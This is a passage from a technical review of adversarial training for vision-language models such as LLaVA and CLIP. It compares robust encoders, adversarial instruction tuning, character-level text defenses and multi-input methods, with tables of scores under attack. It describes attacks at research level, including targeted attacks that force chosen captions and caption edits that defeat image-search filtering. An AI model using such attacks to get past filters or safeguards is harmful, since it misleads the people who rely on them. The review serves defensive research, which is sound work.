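| Encoder and instruction tuning | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
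| CLIP, clean images | 100.3 / 54.6 | 9.6 / 14.0 | 5.1 / 12.5 | 1.1 / 0 |
| CLIP, attacked images | 54.8 / 36.6 | 3.3 / 8.4 | 1.8 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, clean images | 96.1 / 51.9 | 81.5 / 43.0 | 64.1 / 32.5 | 41.6 / 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, attacked images | 92.1 / 49.4 | 81.2 / 43.0 | 65.3 / 34.0 | 43.5 / 30.2 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the clean caption score and did not improve robustness. The zeros under APGD-Ensemble are slightly too low, since the scores for the separate tests average 0.8 CIDEr and 0.3% accuracy. They are also of little use for judging whether training made the model more vulnerable, because its scores were already close to zero without it. The single APGD attack is more informative. At 4/255, the budget used in training, adversarial training lowered the caption score under attack from 9.6 to 3.3 and accuracy from 14.0% to 8.4%,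 so a mismatch between the training and test budgets can't explain the failure.

The model still relied on the image vectors and had no way to undo the damage to them. Its score fell from 49.0% on clean VQAv2 questions to 1.1% on attacked ones, whereas a model that ignored images and answered from the question alone would score the same on both.

This may be because attacks shift the visual tokens much further when the encoder is not robust. In LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, Malik and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 between the tokens of an attacked image and those of the clean image. In the adversarially trained model with a robust encoder, it was about 0.95. A language model can plausibly learn to tolerate the smaller shift. To handle the larger shift, it has to answer correctly from tokens that may resemble those of a different picture, and learning to do so could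 make it worse at interpreting ordinary images. Malik and colleagues describe the result as destabilised alignment between vision and language.

Starting the attacks earlier, so that they covered both stages of LLaVA's training, brought the captioning score on clean images back up slightly, to 60.8, but the average scores under APGD-Ensemble stayed at zero.

*Double Visual Defense* had already reported the same failure in January 2025. Adversarial instruction tuning of a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder produced what the paper calls "a completely crashed model", though it gives no scores. The team let the encoder change during instruction tuning, so freezing the encoder is probably not the cause of the failure.

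Both teams conclude that the encoder must be robust first. Their experiments compare ordinary CLIP with encoders adversarially trained at web scale. Neither team reports adversarial instruction tuning from an encoder of intermediate robustness, such as FARE, so it is unknown how robust the encoder must be.

### Starting from a robust encoder

With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning raised the caption score under APGD-Ensemble from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. This comparison isolates the effect of attacking the training images, because the architecture, frozen encoder and instruction data are the same.

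The gain in question answering is more convincing than the gain in captioning. It appears on all four question sets, from 1.9 percentage points on TextVQA to 5.2 on VQAv2. Captions improved by 3.0 CIDEr on COCO but only 0.8 on Flickr30k, and a gain of 0.8 on 500 images could easily be chance.

Adversarial training made almost no difference under the single APGD attack at 4/255, but it added 4.0 CIDEr on COCO and 3.2 points on VQAv2 under APGD-Ensemble at the same budget. The most likely explanation is that the weaker single attack misses perturbations that work against the model without adversarial training, which makes that model look as robust as the adversarially trained one. Malik and colleagues also tried two attacks from the C&W family and got results consistent with those from APGD. The gains are therefore unlikely to be specific to the method that generated the training images.

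Adversarial training lowers question-answering accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points and, by the published average, lowers caption scores by 4.0 CIDEr. The caption drop may be larger, because the separate clean scores after adversarial training, 112.8 on COCO and 64.8 on Flickr30k, average 88.8, not the published 92.1. With those scores, the drop is 7.3 CIDEr, almost four times the gain under attack.

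It is unclear whether the gain carries over to other designs. Malik and colleagues also placed the robust encoder in OpenFlamingo, which has a cross-attention connector, and it beat both CLIP and FARE on every task. They report only ordinary training for that model, so the results support the encoder but don't test adversarial training of the parts that follow it.

### Which parts to train, at which stage, with how many steps

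Malik and colleagues varied their recipe in three ways, always with AdvXLCLIP-L and always testing with APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

Attacking images in the first stage as well as the second changed little, so it isn't worth the extra compute. The caption score was 42.0 instead of 43.5, and the question-answering score was 30.7% instead of 30.2%. The first stage trains only the connector, which can apparently learn the same tolerance to attacks just as well in the second stage.

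The number of attack steps mattered up to a point:

| Attack steps in training | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 42.7 | 29.8 |

A single step gave about a third of the gain in question answering. The difference between three and five steps is too small to rank them, so it doesn't justify the extra computation for five. *RobustVLA* (2025), which adversarially trains a robot policy on perturbed images and movements, instead recommends more steps to strengthen the training, although they take more memory and time. It warns against large perturbation budgets because small perturbations in training already protected its model against larger noise in testing. The best number of steps may well depend on the model and task.

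When Malik and colleagues let the encoder's weights change during adversarial instruction tuning, caption scores under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, well below the 41.6 that the model scored without adversarial instruction tuning. VQAv2 accuracy under attack fell from 42.8% to 39.2%, while clean performance rose slightly.

They attribute the encoder's robustness to its pretraining and argue that instruction tuning overwrites some of it. The encoder was pretrained on web-scale image data, whereas instruction tuning uses far fewer images and weak three-step attacks. If the encoder can change during tuning, it can fit those images and attacks at the expense of others. The loss from AdvXL's extra ImageNet stage followed the same pattern. However, the result applies to one way of updating the encoder, and a gentler one might do less damage.

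### Attacks in both pretraining and instruction tuning

*Double Visual Defense* uses attacked images from the start of the encoder's training to the end of LLaVA's. Its first defence is the ΔCLIP encoder. For each batch of images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, the attacker perturbs the images to raise this loss, summed over the batch, and the trainer adjusts the encoder $\phi$ to lower it:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_k+\delta_k),\,\psi(t_i))/\tau}}.$$

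The first term is small when the attacked image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when the caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. The learned constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches. TeCoA's loss resembles the first term, with class names in place of captions.

Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder $\psi$ beforehand on clean data and then froze it. They mixed the original web captions with an equal number of machine-written ones, and added a second loss for generating captions because it helped both clean and attacked scores in early experiments. They made the attacks stronger as the images got larger:

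| Image width | Samples | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 224 pixels | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 336 pixels | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

The second defence is adversarial instruction tuning of a LLaVA built on ΔCLIP. It uses the same objective as Malik and colleagues but also trains the encoder, at one-twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues trained one version with three attack steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255. The 8/255 version took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs. Training the encoder took much more compute, a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, but anyone can reuse the result.

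The scores below come from an attack procedure that, like APGD-Ensemble, starts with cheap attacks and saves expensive ones for the images that survive.

| Instruction tuning with ΔCLIP | COCO clean | COCO 4/255 | COCO 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 4/255 | VQAv2 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
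| Attacked at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Training at 4/255 is the better choice for most uses. It improves every attacked score in the table and lowers clean-image scores by only 3.5 CIDEr and one point of accuracy. Training at 8/255 adds 11.3 points on VQAv2 under the strongest attack, but on Flickr30k it lowers the clean caption score from 80.0 to 66.0 and raises the attacked score at 8/255 only from 44.6 to 45.0. On COCO under attack at 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 does worse than one with no adversarial instruction tuning. The paper's claim of little or no loss on clean data fits training at 4/255 much better than training at 8/255.

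The benefit is larger against targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues used 5,000-step attacks to try to make each model output six target sentences, with ten photographs per sentence. At 4/255, no attempt succeeded against any ΔCLIP model. At 16/255, twice the largest training budget, 55% of attempts succeeded after ordinary instruction tuning, 20% after adversarial tuning at 4/255, and 3.3% after adversarial tuning at 8/255. The adversarially tuned models' captions also matched the pictures better under these attacks, scoring 41.2 and 37.0, compared with 18.3 after ordinary tuning. The percentages are rough because each model faced only 60 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 33 successes and two.

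The perturbations remained faint noise in attacks on ordinary CLIP, but in attacks on the adversarially tuned models at 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear in the image as visible writing. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that training on images containing hostile text might improve robustness further, but they did not try it.

### Where the gain comes from

Both teams get most of their improvement over FARE from the encoder. For Malik and colleagues, a robust encoder accounts for 94% of the gain in captioning under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 and 73% of the gain in question answering. In *Double Visual Defense*, the shares are 90% on COCO and 64% on VQAv2. The rest comes from adversarial instruction tuning. The encoder's share has the same confounds as the earlier comparisons with FARE, so it can't be credited to adversarial pretraining alone.

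In both papers, instruction tuning helps more with question answering than with captioning. This may be because the encoder trains without questions, so the model can learn which details to recover from an attacked image to answer a question only when it is trained as a whole.

The papers differ on why pretraining works. Wang and colleagues credit the variety of web data and suspect that brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, while Malik and colleagues emphasize the role of text and not being tied to CLIP's vectors. Neither paper's results can distinguish between these explanations.

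The two studies also got different results from updating the encoder. Malik and colleagues found that it more than erased the gain in captions, while Wang and colleagues updated their encoder, ΔCLIP, and still saw an improvement. The low learning rate or ΔCLIP's larger size may have protected it. Wang and colleagues might have done better still with a frozen encoder, but they do not report that version. Their comparison is also less clean than that of Malik and colleagues, because the adversarially tuned models differ from the ordinary one in both the attacks and the encoder updates, and the paper mentions LoRA only for the adversarial versions. For someone who already has a robust encoder, freezing it is the better-supported choice.

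### Effects on hallucination

About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that is not in the image. The benchmark has three versions, which choose these absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those shown. The table gives the average F1 score over the three versions on unattacked images.

| Encoder and instruction tuning | Malik and colleagues | Double Visual Defense |
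|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, clean images | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| FARE, no retraining on attacked images | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Web-scale robust encoder, clean images | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Same encoder, attacked at 4/255 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| Same encoder, attacked at 8/255 | not reported | 83.0 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for robustness improves the model's understanding of what is in the image. Their scores rose by 1.4 points after adversarial instruction tuning, with the smallest rise on the hardest version of the test, where the absent object would fit the scene. In *Double Visual Defense*, however, the same kind of training lowered the score by 0.6 points at 4/255 and 1.8 at 8/255. Scores on other clean tests also fell. TextVQA accuracy went from 45.1% to 44.5% at 4/255 and 38.9% at 8/255, and the score on MME, a broad test of perception, went from 1,442 to 1,399 and 1,326.

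The frozen encoder may explain why one team saw a rise and the other a fall, but differences this small could also come from training details. The choice of encoder matters far more. Every model with a web-scale robust encoder beats FARE by at least five points, but none matches ordinary CLIP.

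## Adversarial training for altered text and for several inputs at once

The methods described so far attack only images during training, so they do not prepare a model for altered text. FARE and TeCoA leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged.

Text attacks cannot use the small gradient steps or the simple epsilon limit of pixel attacks, and the lack of such a limit is a particular problem in training. For example, changing one letter in a question about the colour of a shirt can turn it into a question about a skirt, and the original answer, "yellow", may then be wrong. Training the model to keep answering "yellow" teaches it to confuse the two words.

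Researchers usually limit a text attack by its Levenshtein distance, the number of token or character insertions, deletions and replacements that separate the altered text from the original. Token attacks often allow only replacements with similar vectors, but this is a weak guarantee of similar meaning. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) chose to work with characters instead, citing one team whose token attacks changed the meaning of the sentence 56.5% of the time.

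### LEAF, a robust text encoder for CLIP

Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to captions. It trains the text encoder $\psi$ to give an altered caption $S_i'$ nearly the same vector that the original encoder $\psi_0$ gave the unaltered caption $S_i$:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i \; \max_{\substack{d(S_i, S_i') \le k \\ S_i' \in C(S_i)}} \|\psi(S_i') - \psi_0(S_i)\|_2^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of character edits, $k$ is the maximum number the attacker may make, and $C(S_i)$ is the set of permitted results. LEAF trains with $k=1$.

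The permitted set is meant to preserve the caption's meaning. It includes only edits that reduce the number of English dictionary words in the caption, so "bear" can become "bexr" but not "beer". Without this rule, attacks on an image generator changed "stop sign" to "shop sign", and the generator correctly drew a shop sign. The rule can still allow a change to another real word, as when one attack changed "grass" to "grads", which was missing from the dictionary.

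A 20-character caption has 41 places for an edit, counting the characters and the gaps before, between and after them. To find a damaging edit, the trainer samples 50 places at random, tries a space in each, and keeps the place where the space moves the vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. The encoder can process each set of 50 variants in parallel, so a batch of 128 captions takes about 3 seconds. Charmer, an earlier and more thorough attack, takes 15 to 118 seconds depending on its settings, and training with it improved accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points more.

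Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on 80,000 captions and tested every pairing of ordinary and robust encoders. In the text test, AG-News, CLIP sorts news articles into four topics by comparing each article's vector with those of four pictures, one per topic. The attacker may change one character, using Charmer to choose the change. The image test is ImageNet at 2/255. All figures are percentages for CLIP ViT-L/14.

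| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| FARE | Ordinary | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary | LEAF | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Adding LEAF to FARE raises accuracy under attack on news by almost 19 points and lowers accuracy on ImageNet by about two points. Even with both robust encoders, changing a single character lowered accuracy to between 23% and 44% on three sets of reviews that CLIP had to label positive or negative, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ordinary CLIP scored between 7% and 21% under the same attack.

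When the team dropped the rule about dictionary words, accuracy under attack on AG-News rose to 66.3%, but clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, and to 53.3% when training also allowed two edits. ImageNet classification depends on text vectors for the class names, and the team found that these had moved closer together, as would be expected if the encoder had learned to treat words with similar spellings as the same word.

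To test retrieval, the team used 1,000 COCO captions as search queries and let the attacker edit each one to resemble an unrelated sentence. Ordinary CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of unaltered queries, 37.3% after one edit and 30.7% after two. With both robust encoders, the figures were 48.7%, 45.1% and 40.2%. Such attacks are a practical concern because some developers use CLIP to find and filter out offensive images.

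The gains in image generation are smaller. The team put LEAF encoders into two versions of the openly released image generator Stable Diffusion and used another CLIP model to score how well each picture matched the original caption. After two edits, the larger version averaged 27.1 with LEAF and 24.7 without it, compared with about 32 for both on unaltered captions. After one edit, LEAF barely helped the smaller version on COCO captions (28.0 against 27.5) and slightly hurt it on Flickr30k captions. Some of the failures LEAF reduces are severe. With the ordinary encoder, two edits to a caption about a grizzly bear made the smaller version draw a footballer.

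LEAF is useful for systems that use CLIP's text encoder, such as image search and some image generators. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the image and text encoders separately, and they warn that an attack optimised over both inputs together might still succeed. LEAF does not protect the prompts of chat models such as LLaVA, which take only the image encoder from CLIP and pass the user's question straight to a language model with its own word vectors. It also does not help with words inside images, because these are processed by the image encoder.

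### Training on attacked images and attacked text together

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP against attacks on both images and text. Their method, MMCoA, updates both encoders. Each image is paired with a label written as a sentence, such as "This is a photo of a cat". MMCoA perturbs the image by up to 1/255 and replaces one word of the label using BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the sentence. Half of the loss trains CLIP to match the attacked image with the clean label, and the other half trains it to match the clean image with the attacked label.

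After training on ImageNet, MMCoA scored 22.9% on that dataset when the attacker altered both inputs, compared with 12.0% for TeCoA. On the 14 other datasets tested, the averages were 21.9% and 20.5%. This smaller gap suggests that much of what the text encoder learned was specific to ImageNet. BERT-Attack mostly replaces the class name, so training may have taught the encoder which substitutes go with ImageNet's 1,000 names, without making it much better at handling altered words generally.

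*Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) describes multimodal adversarial training (MAT), which uses full captions instead of class labels. MAT first replaces one word of the caption, then takes two gradient steps on the image to move it away from the altered caption. It trains the whole model to match the attacked image with the attacked caption. Zhou and colleagues had rejected that pairing because they thought two corrupted inputs give no useful guidance, but it worked well in MAT. The two teams used different tasks and data, so their results don't show which pairing is better.

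The main test is retrieval on Flickr30k, under an attack that changes one word and moves pixels by up to 2/255. After ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 0.6% of attacked images. Training on attacked images alone raised this to 27.5%, and MAT raised it to 37.5%. Both robust models scored about 83% on clean inputs, down from 92.1%. MAT used two gradient steps per image and took slightly less time per training step than the image-only version, which used ten.

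Waseda and colleagues raised the score further, to 45.6%, by training with five human captions per image instead of one. They argue that a picture has many valid descriptions and that training should reflect this. A controlled test on COCO suggests that the amount of data matters more. Adding 60,000 new images and captions as separate pairs raised the score under attack from 10.8% to 15.5%. Using the same additions to give each original image and caption several partners raised it to 16.3%.

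Attention-guided training targets a model's attention weights, which determine how much each image patch or word contributes to its result. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, found that attacks on CLIP shift the attention between image and text and distort the attention within each. They train CLIP on attacked images and text to keep its attention close to what it was on clean inputs, and use the original CLIP as a reference to preserve performance on unfamiliar data. They also combine attention from early and late layers, and report better results than earlier methods across 15 datasets. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* supports the premise that attacks disrupt attention across inputs, finding that changing only the image also shifts which words a model relies on.

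Some work from 2026 still attacks only the image, including *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), which uses richer descriptions to build image attacks that survive small changes of wording. None of the joint-training experiments above uses a LLaVA-type chat model. Training such models on both inputs to resist jailbreaks is a separate problem, covered later.

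### Whether training on one input protects the other

Three of these teams measured how training on attacked images affects accuracy under text attacks. The table compares three versions of each model: one trained without attacks, one trained on attacked images, and one trained on attacked images and attacked text. The figures show percentage accuracy when only the text is attacked.

| Study | Model and test | No attacks | Images only | Both |
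|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CLIP, AG-News | 44.7 | 44.5 | 63.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 96.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 62.3 | 48.0 | 75.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP, TinyImageNet | 30.0 | 16.3 | 54.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP, ImageNet | 17.6 | 13.4 | 41.3 |
| Waseda and colleagues | CLIP, Flickr30k | 75.4 | 64.7 | 72.2 |
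| Waseda and colleagues | CLIP, COCO | 36.9 | 30.6 | 42.9 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ALBEF, Flickr30k | 79.1 | 72.1 | 77.1 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ALBEF, COCO | 49.0 | 48.5 | 55.4 |
| Waseda and colleagues | BLIP, COCO | 39.2 | 37.6 | 54.7 |

ALBEF and BLIP are other models that match images with text. Training on attacked images did not improve resistance to text attacks in any of the ten comparisons, and it worsened the score in most of them. The result in the first row is the least surprising, because FARE doesn't change the text encoder.

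In Zhou and colleagues' results, ordinary fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images raises CLIP's accuracy under text attack on that dataset from 79.7% to 96.2%. Adversarial training on images alone raises it only to 86.8%. The improvement over CLIP without fine-tuning therefore comes from learning the dataset, and training on attacked images removes some of it.

Some of the harm is a loss of general accuracy, since image-only training also lowered every clean score in Waseda and colleagues' tests. As a share of the clean score, accuracy under text attack fell in three of their five comparisons and rose in two. The safest conclusion is that image-only training does not protect against altered text and modestly reduces accuracy.

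Training on text doesn't protect images either. With LEAF alone, ImageNet accuracy under image attack stayed at zero. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on attacked labels, accuracy under image attack was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet (3.1% against 3.9%), TinyImageNet (0.9% against 4.6%) and CIFAR-10 (28.9% against 63.9%), and a little higher on CIFAR-100 (9.9% against 6.5%).

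A defender who expects altered text has to train on it, but adding text attacks to image training only slightly reduces resistance to altered images. On Flickr30k, CLIP scored 77.4% under image attacks with MAT and 77.7% with image-only training. In captioning, where the model receives no text to attack, BLIP scored 74.4 CIDEr with MAT and 77.8 with FARE.

### Models with more than two inputs

Some models also process audio, video or depth measurements, and some of these inputs are easier to attack than others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed their method, VARMAT, to account for this difference in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*. They used a small model that judges sentiment or detects humour from video, text and audio, and another version that recognises digits from images and sound. They attack the encoded features of each input, so they don't have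 to define what counts as an edit to words or limit how much the sound can change.

If $x_m$ stands for the features of input $m$, a small attack raises the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m \, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\| \, \|x_m\|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the attack's strength relative to the size of the features and $w_m$ is the share of the budget spent on input $m$. An input is vulnerable if it has large features or if the loss changes quickly with them. VARMAT updates the whole model on attacked features and adds a penalty for large gradients, which falls most heavily on the weakest input.

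The strongest attack in the tests allocates more of its budget to the more vulnerable inputs. On the sentiment data, it reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 77.9% to zero. A standard form of fast adversarial training, which uses one attack step, kept accuracy at 55.1%, and adding VARMAT raised it to 64.9%. VARMAT's gains over three other forms of fast training were smaller, at most 6.1 points. On the digit data, accuracy under the same attack never exceeded 8.5%, and reaching that level lowered accuracy on clean inputs by over five points.

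Zhang and colleagues also trained models against attacks on only video, the weakest input. When they then attacked all three inputs, these models scored 1 to 4 points below models trained against attacks on all three with three of the fast methods, and 3 points above them with the fourth. Training against attacks on the weakest input can therefore provide most of the protection against a combined attack. This doesn't show that video training protects text or audio, because the test attack could still damage video.

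Whether VARMAT protects the raw inputs is less clear. When the team attacked those instead, the version with the largest gain on sentiment data scored only 9.6%, while the other three scored between 39% and 54%. These attacks may have produced unnatural inputs, and there is no matching score for adversarial training without VARMAT. A penalty on gradients may also hide the weakness from gradient-based attacks without fixing it, and the team tested no other kind.

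Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, defend models that map many kinds of input into one shared space of vectors. They attack six kinds: images, video, recordings from event cameras (which register changes in brightness), 3D point clouds, thermal images and audio. They do not attack text, which only supplies the class descriptions. They freeze the encoders and add a small network, called a head, after each one. The head first learns to reproduce the encoder's vectors for clean inputs, then trains on inputs attacked at 8/255. The heads train separately, so training on attacked audio, for example, can't make the image head more robust.

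With heads trained on class labels, the published accuracy of one model, UniBind, under attack at 8/255 rose from 1.5% to 48.3% on audio and from 0.2% to 98.6% on thermal images. But UniBind scored only 74.5% on clean thermal images with the same head. Accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. The thermal score also rose with the attack budget, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255, although the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. The attacks evidently failed to find damaging inputs for the defended model. One possible reason is that the head had learned to recognise traces of the attack used in training.

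The scores for ordinary ImageNet images don't have this problem, and they improved only slightly. The best of the three training losses raised accuracy at 8/255 from 0.3% to 5.3%. As with adversarial instruction tuning of LLaVA on top of ordinary CLIP, training the later parts of the model did little to make up for a fragile encoder.

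## Encoder choice, resolution, model size and connector

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Developers have to choose an encoder, an image resolution, a language model and a connector anyway. If one of those choices also made a model hard to attack, developers would get that protection with almost no extra compute or loss of accuracy.

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this idea in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*. They compared LLaVA-style models that differed in one component at a time and had no adversarial training. They took 1,000 examples from each of six captioning and question-answering datasets and attacked the images with full access to the model's weights. FGSM, the weakest of their three attacks, takes one gradient step, while APGD and its simpler predecessor, PGD,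 take 100.

### A different image encoder

Four of the models combine the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna, with different encoders that take images 224 pixels wide. One uses CLIP and another uses SigLIP, a later encoder. Both encoders learned from captioned web images. The third model uses DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the fourth uses a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The table shows COCO caption scores (CIDEr) under APGD and includes higher-resolution versions of CLIP and SigLIP for the next comparison.

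| Encoder | Image width | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 224 | 116.4 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| SigLIP | 224 | 118.7 | 59.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| DINOv2 | 224 | 104.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet classifier | 224 | 101.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| CLIP | 336 | 119.0 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| SigLIP | 384 | 124.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

No encoder gives useful protection at 8/255. DINOv2 and the ImageNet classifier score below 3, about the same as human captions paired with the wrong photographs. On VQAv2, the four 224-pixel models fell from 65–74% accuracy to 21–30%. The remaining correct answers are weak evidence of robustness, because Malik and colleagues measured a similar 26.3% for LLaVA with CLIP under a single APGD attack at 8/255, but zero under APGD-Ensemble.

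This comparison tests training data and methods more than architecture, because CLIP, DINOv2 and the ImageNet classifier are all large vision transformers of nearly the same design. Ordinary pretraining, with or without captions, evidently doesn't make that design robust, but adversarial pretraining of the same ViT-L/14 design, as in AdvXLCLIP-L, makes it much more robust.

CLIP seems to resist attack well at 4/255, where DINOv2 has already collapsed. This is more likely because the attack was weak than because CLIP and SigLIP were trained on a wider range of web images, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues, who developed DAFT, lowered LLaVA's COCO score with ordinary CLIP to 7.9 at 2/255, half the budget. Their attack made a second attempt, at higher numerical precision, on images that survived the first. DINOv2 may take less effort to attack than CLIP, but that matters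 little if the attacker can run a stronger attack.

The raw scores under the single-step attack also exaggerate the difference. FGSM at 8/255 left the CLIP model with a score of 94.2 and the DINOv2 model with 81.8, but the DINOv2 model started lower, and each model kept about four-fifths of its clean score.

### Higher resolution

Raising the width of a square image from 224 to 336 pixels more than doubles the number of colour values. This gives the language model more detail but also gives an attacker more values to change. A high-resolution model should therefore be somewhat easier to attack at the same perturbation budget.

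The results at 4/255 fit that expectation. CLIP scored 30.2 at the higher resolution and 87.1 at the lower one, and SigLIP showed a similar gap. At 8/255, however, high-resolution CLIP did better than the lower-resolution version on five of the six datasets, and high-resolution SigLIP did better on three.

The attack's unreliability probably explains this reversal. High-resolution CLIP scored slightly higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, so the attack at 16/255 must have missed more damaging perturbations within its limit. When Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA with 336-pixel CLIP at 8/255, its COCO score fell to 6.3, the same as the 224-pixel model's score in the table. The two teams' models and test images differ, but this result removes the main reason to think resolution helps.

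Higher resolution helps in ordinary use, especially with reading text. SigLIP's clean accuracy on TextVQA rose from 38.8% to 55.1% when image width increased from 224 to 384 pixels. Under APGD at 8/255, accuracy was 5.3% at the lower resolution and 6.7% at the higher one, so the attack removed nearly all of the benefit.

### A larger language model

A larger language model might be more robust to image attacks, either by detecting incoherent image vectors or by relying on knowledge learned in training. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this by pairing 336-pixel CLIP with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. The attacked scores below are for APGD at 8/255, in CIDEr for the first two rows and per cent for the rest.

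| Test | 7B, clean | 7B, attacked | 13B, clean | 13B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 119.0 | 12.5 | 123.7 | 7.0 |
| Flickr30k | 77.2 | 7.2 | 77.6 | 4.4 |
| OKVQA | 59.2 | 15.7 | 62.9 | 23.1 |
| TextVQA | 36.7 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 10.5 |
| VizWiz | 39.9 | 9.3 | 41.2 | 7.5 |
| VQAv2 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 33.6 |

The larger model did worse on both captioning sets and on VizWiz, and better on the other three question sets. Averaged over all four question sets, it led by 3.7 points under attack, about the same as its 3.4-point lead on clean images. It answers questions slightly better, perhaps because it guesses better from their wording, but there is no sign that its size protects it. Only the results at 8/255 are usable, because the paper's 13B scores for PGD and APGD at the other two budgets largely repeat the 7B scores to the second decimal place, presumably through a copying error.

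Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the result to the encoder. The attack corrupts the image vectors before they reach the language model, so a larger language model has no better information to work with.

Malik and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this explanation. They computed attacks on one version of LLaVA and tested the altered images on versions with other encoders. All the versions started from the same language model, but each was fine-tuned separately. At 8/255, attacking the version with the robust encoder AdvXL-H lowered that version's COCO score from 108.4 to 44.1. The version with ordinary CLIP still scored 111.8 on the same altered images, compared with 126.5 on clean ones. Ordinary CLIP is not robust, so the perturbations were probably specific to AdvXL-H. Images made to attack FARE, which is a fine-tuned CLIP, lowered the CLIP version's score to 44.9. Attacks here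 transferred much better between related encoders than between versions that shared only a starting language model.

### Two encoders instead of one

Some developers give a model two encoders because each picks up details that the other misses. The second encoder could also provide redundancy, since an image that fools one may not fool the other. In engineering, though, a backup helps only if the two parts tend to fail separately and the system can detect which one has failed.

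Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested two pairs of encoders, DINOv2 with CLIP and DINOv2 with SigLIP. They altered only the copy of the image that went to DINOv2 and gave the second encoder the original. In a real attack, both encoders would normally process the same altered file, so the test measures the benefit of a second encoder under the most favourable conditions.

Under APGD at 8/255, the COCO score of the model with DINOv2 and CLIP fell from 113.8 to 6.0. The model still had clean CLIP vectors with enough information for a good caption (a model that uses CLIP alone at this resolution scores 119.0 on clean images), but it didn't use that information. This is understandable because both encoders always process the same unaltered picture in ordinary training, so no training example requires the model to rely on one and ignore the other.

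The model with DINOv2 and SigLIP kept more of its score, which fell from 125.9 to 25.2. Bhagwatkar and colleagues never attacked SigLIP's copy of the image, so their test can't support their conclusion that including the strongest encoder ensures the best performance under attack. When they attacked a model with SigLIP alone at this resolution, its score fell to 6.9. A score of 25.2 is also poor for a model with one unattacked encoder.

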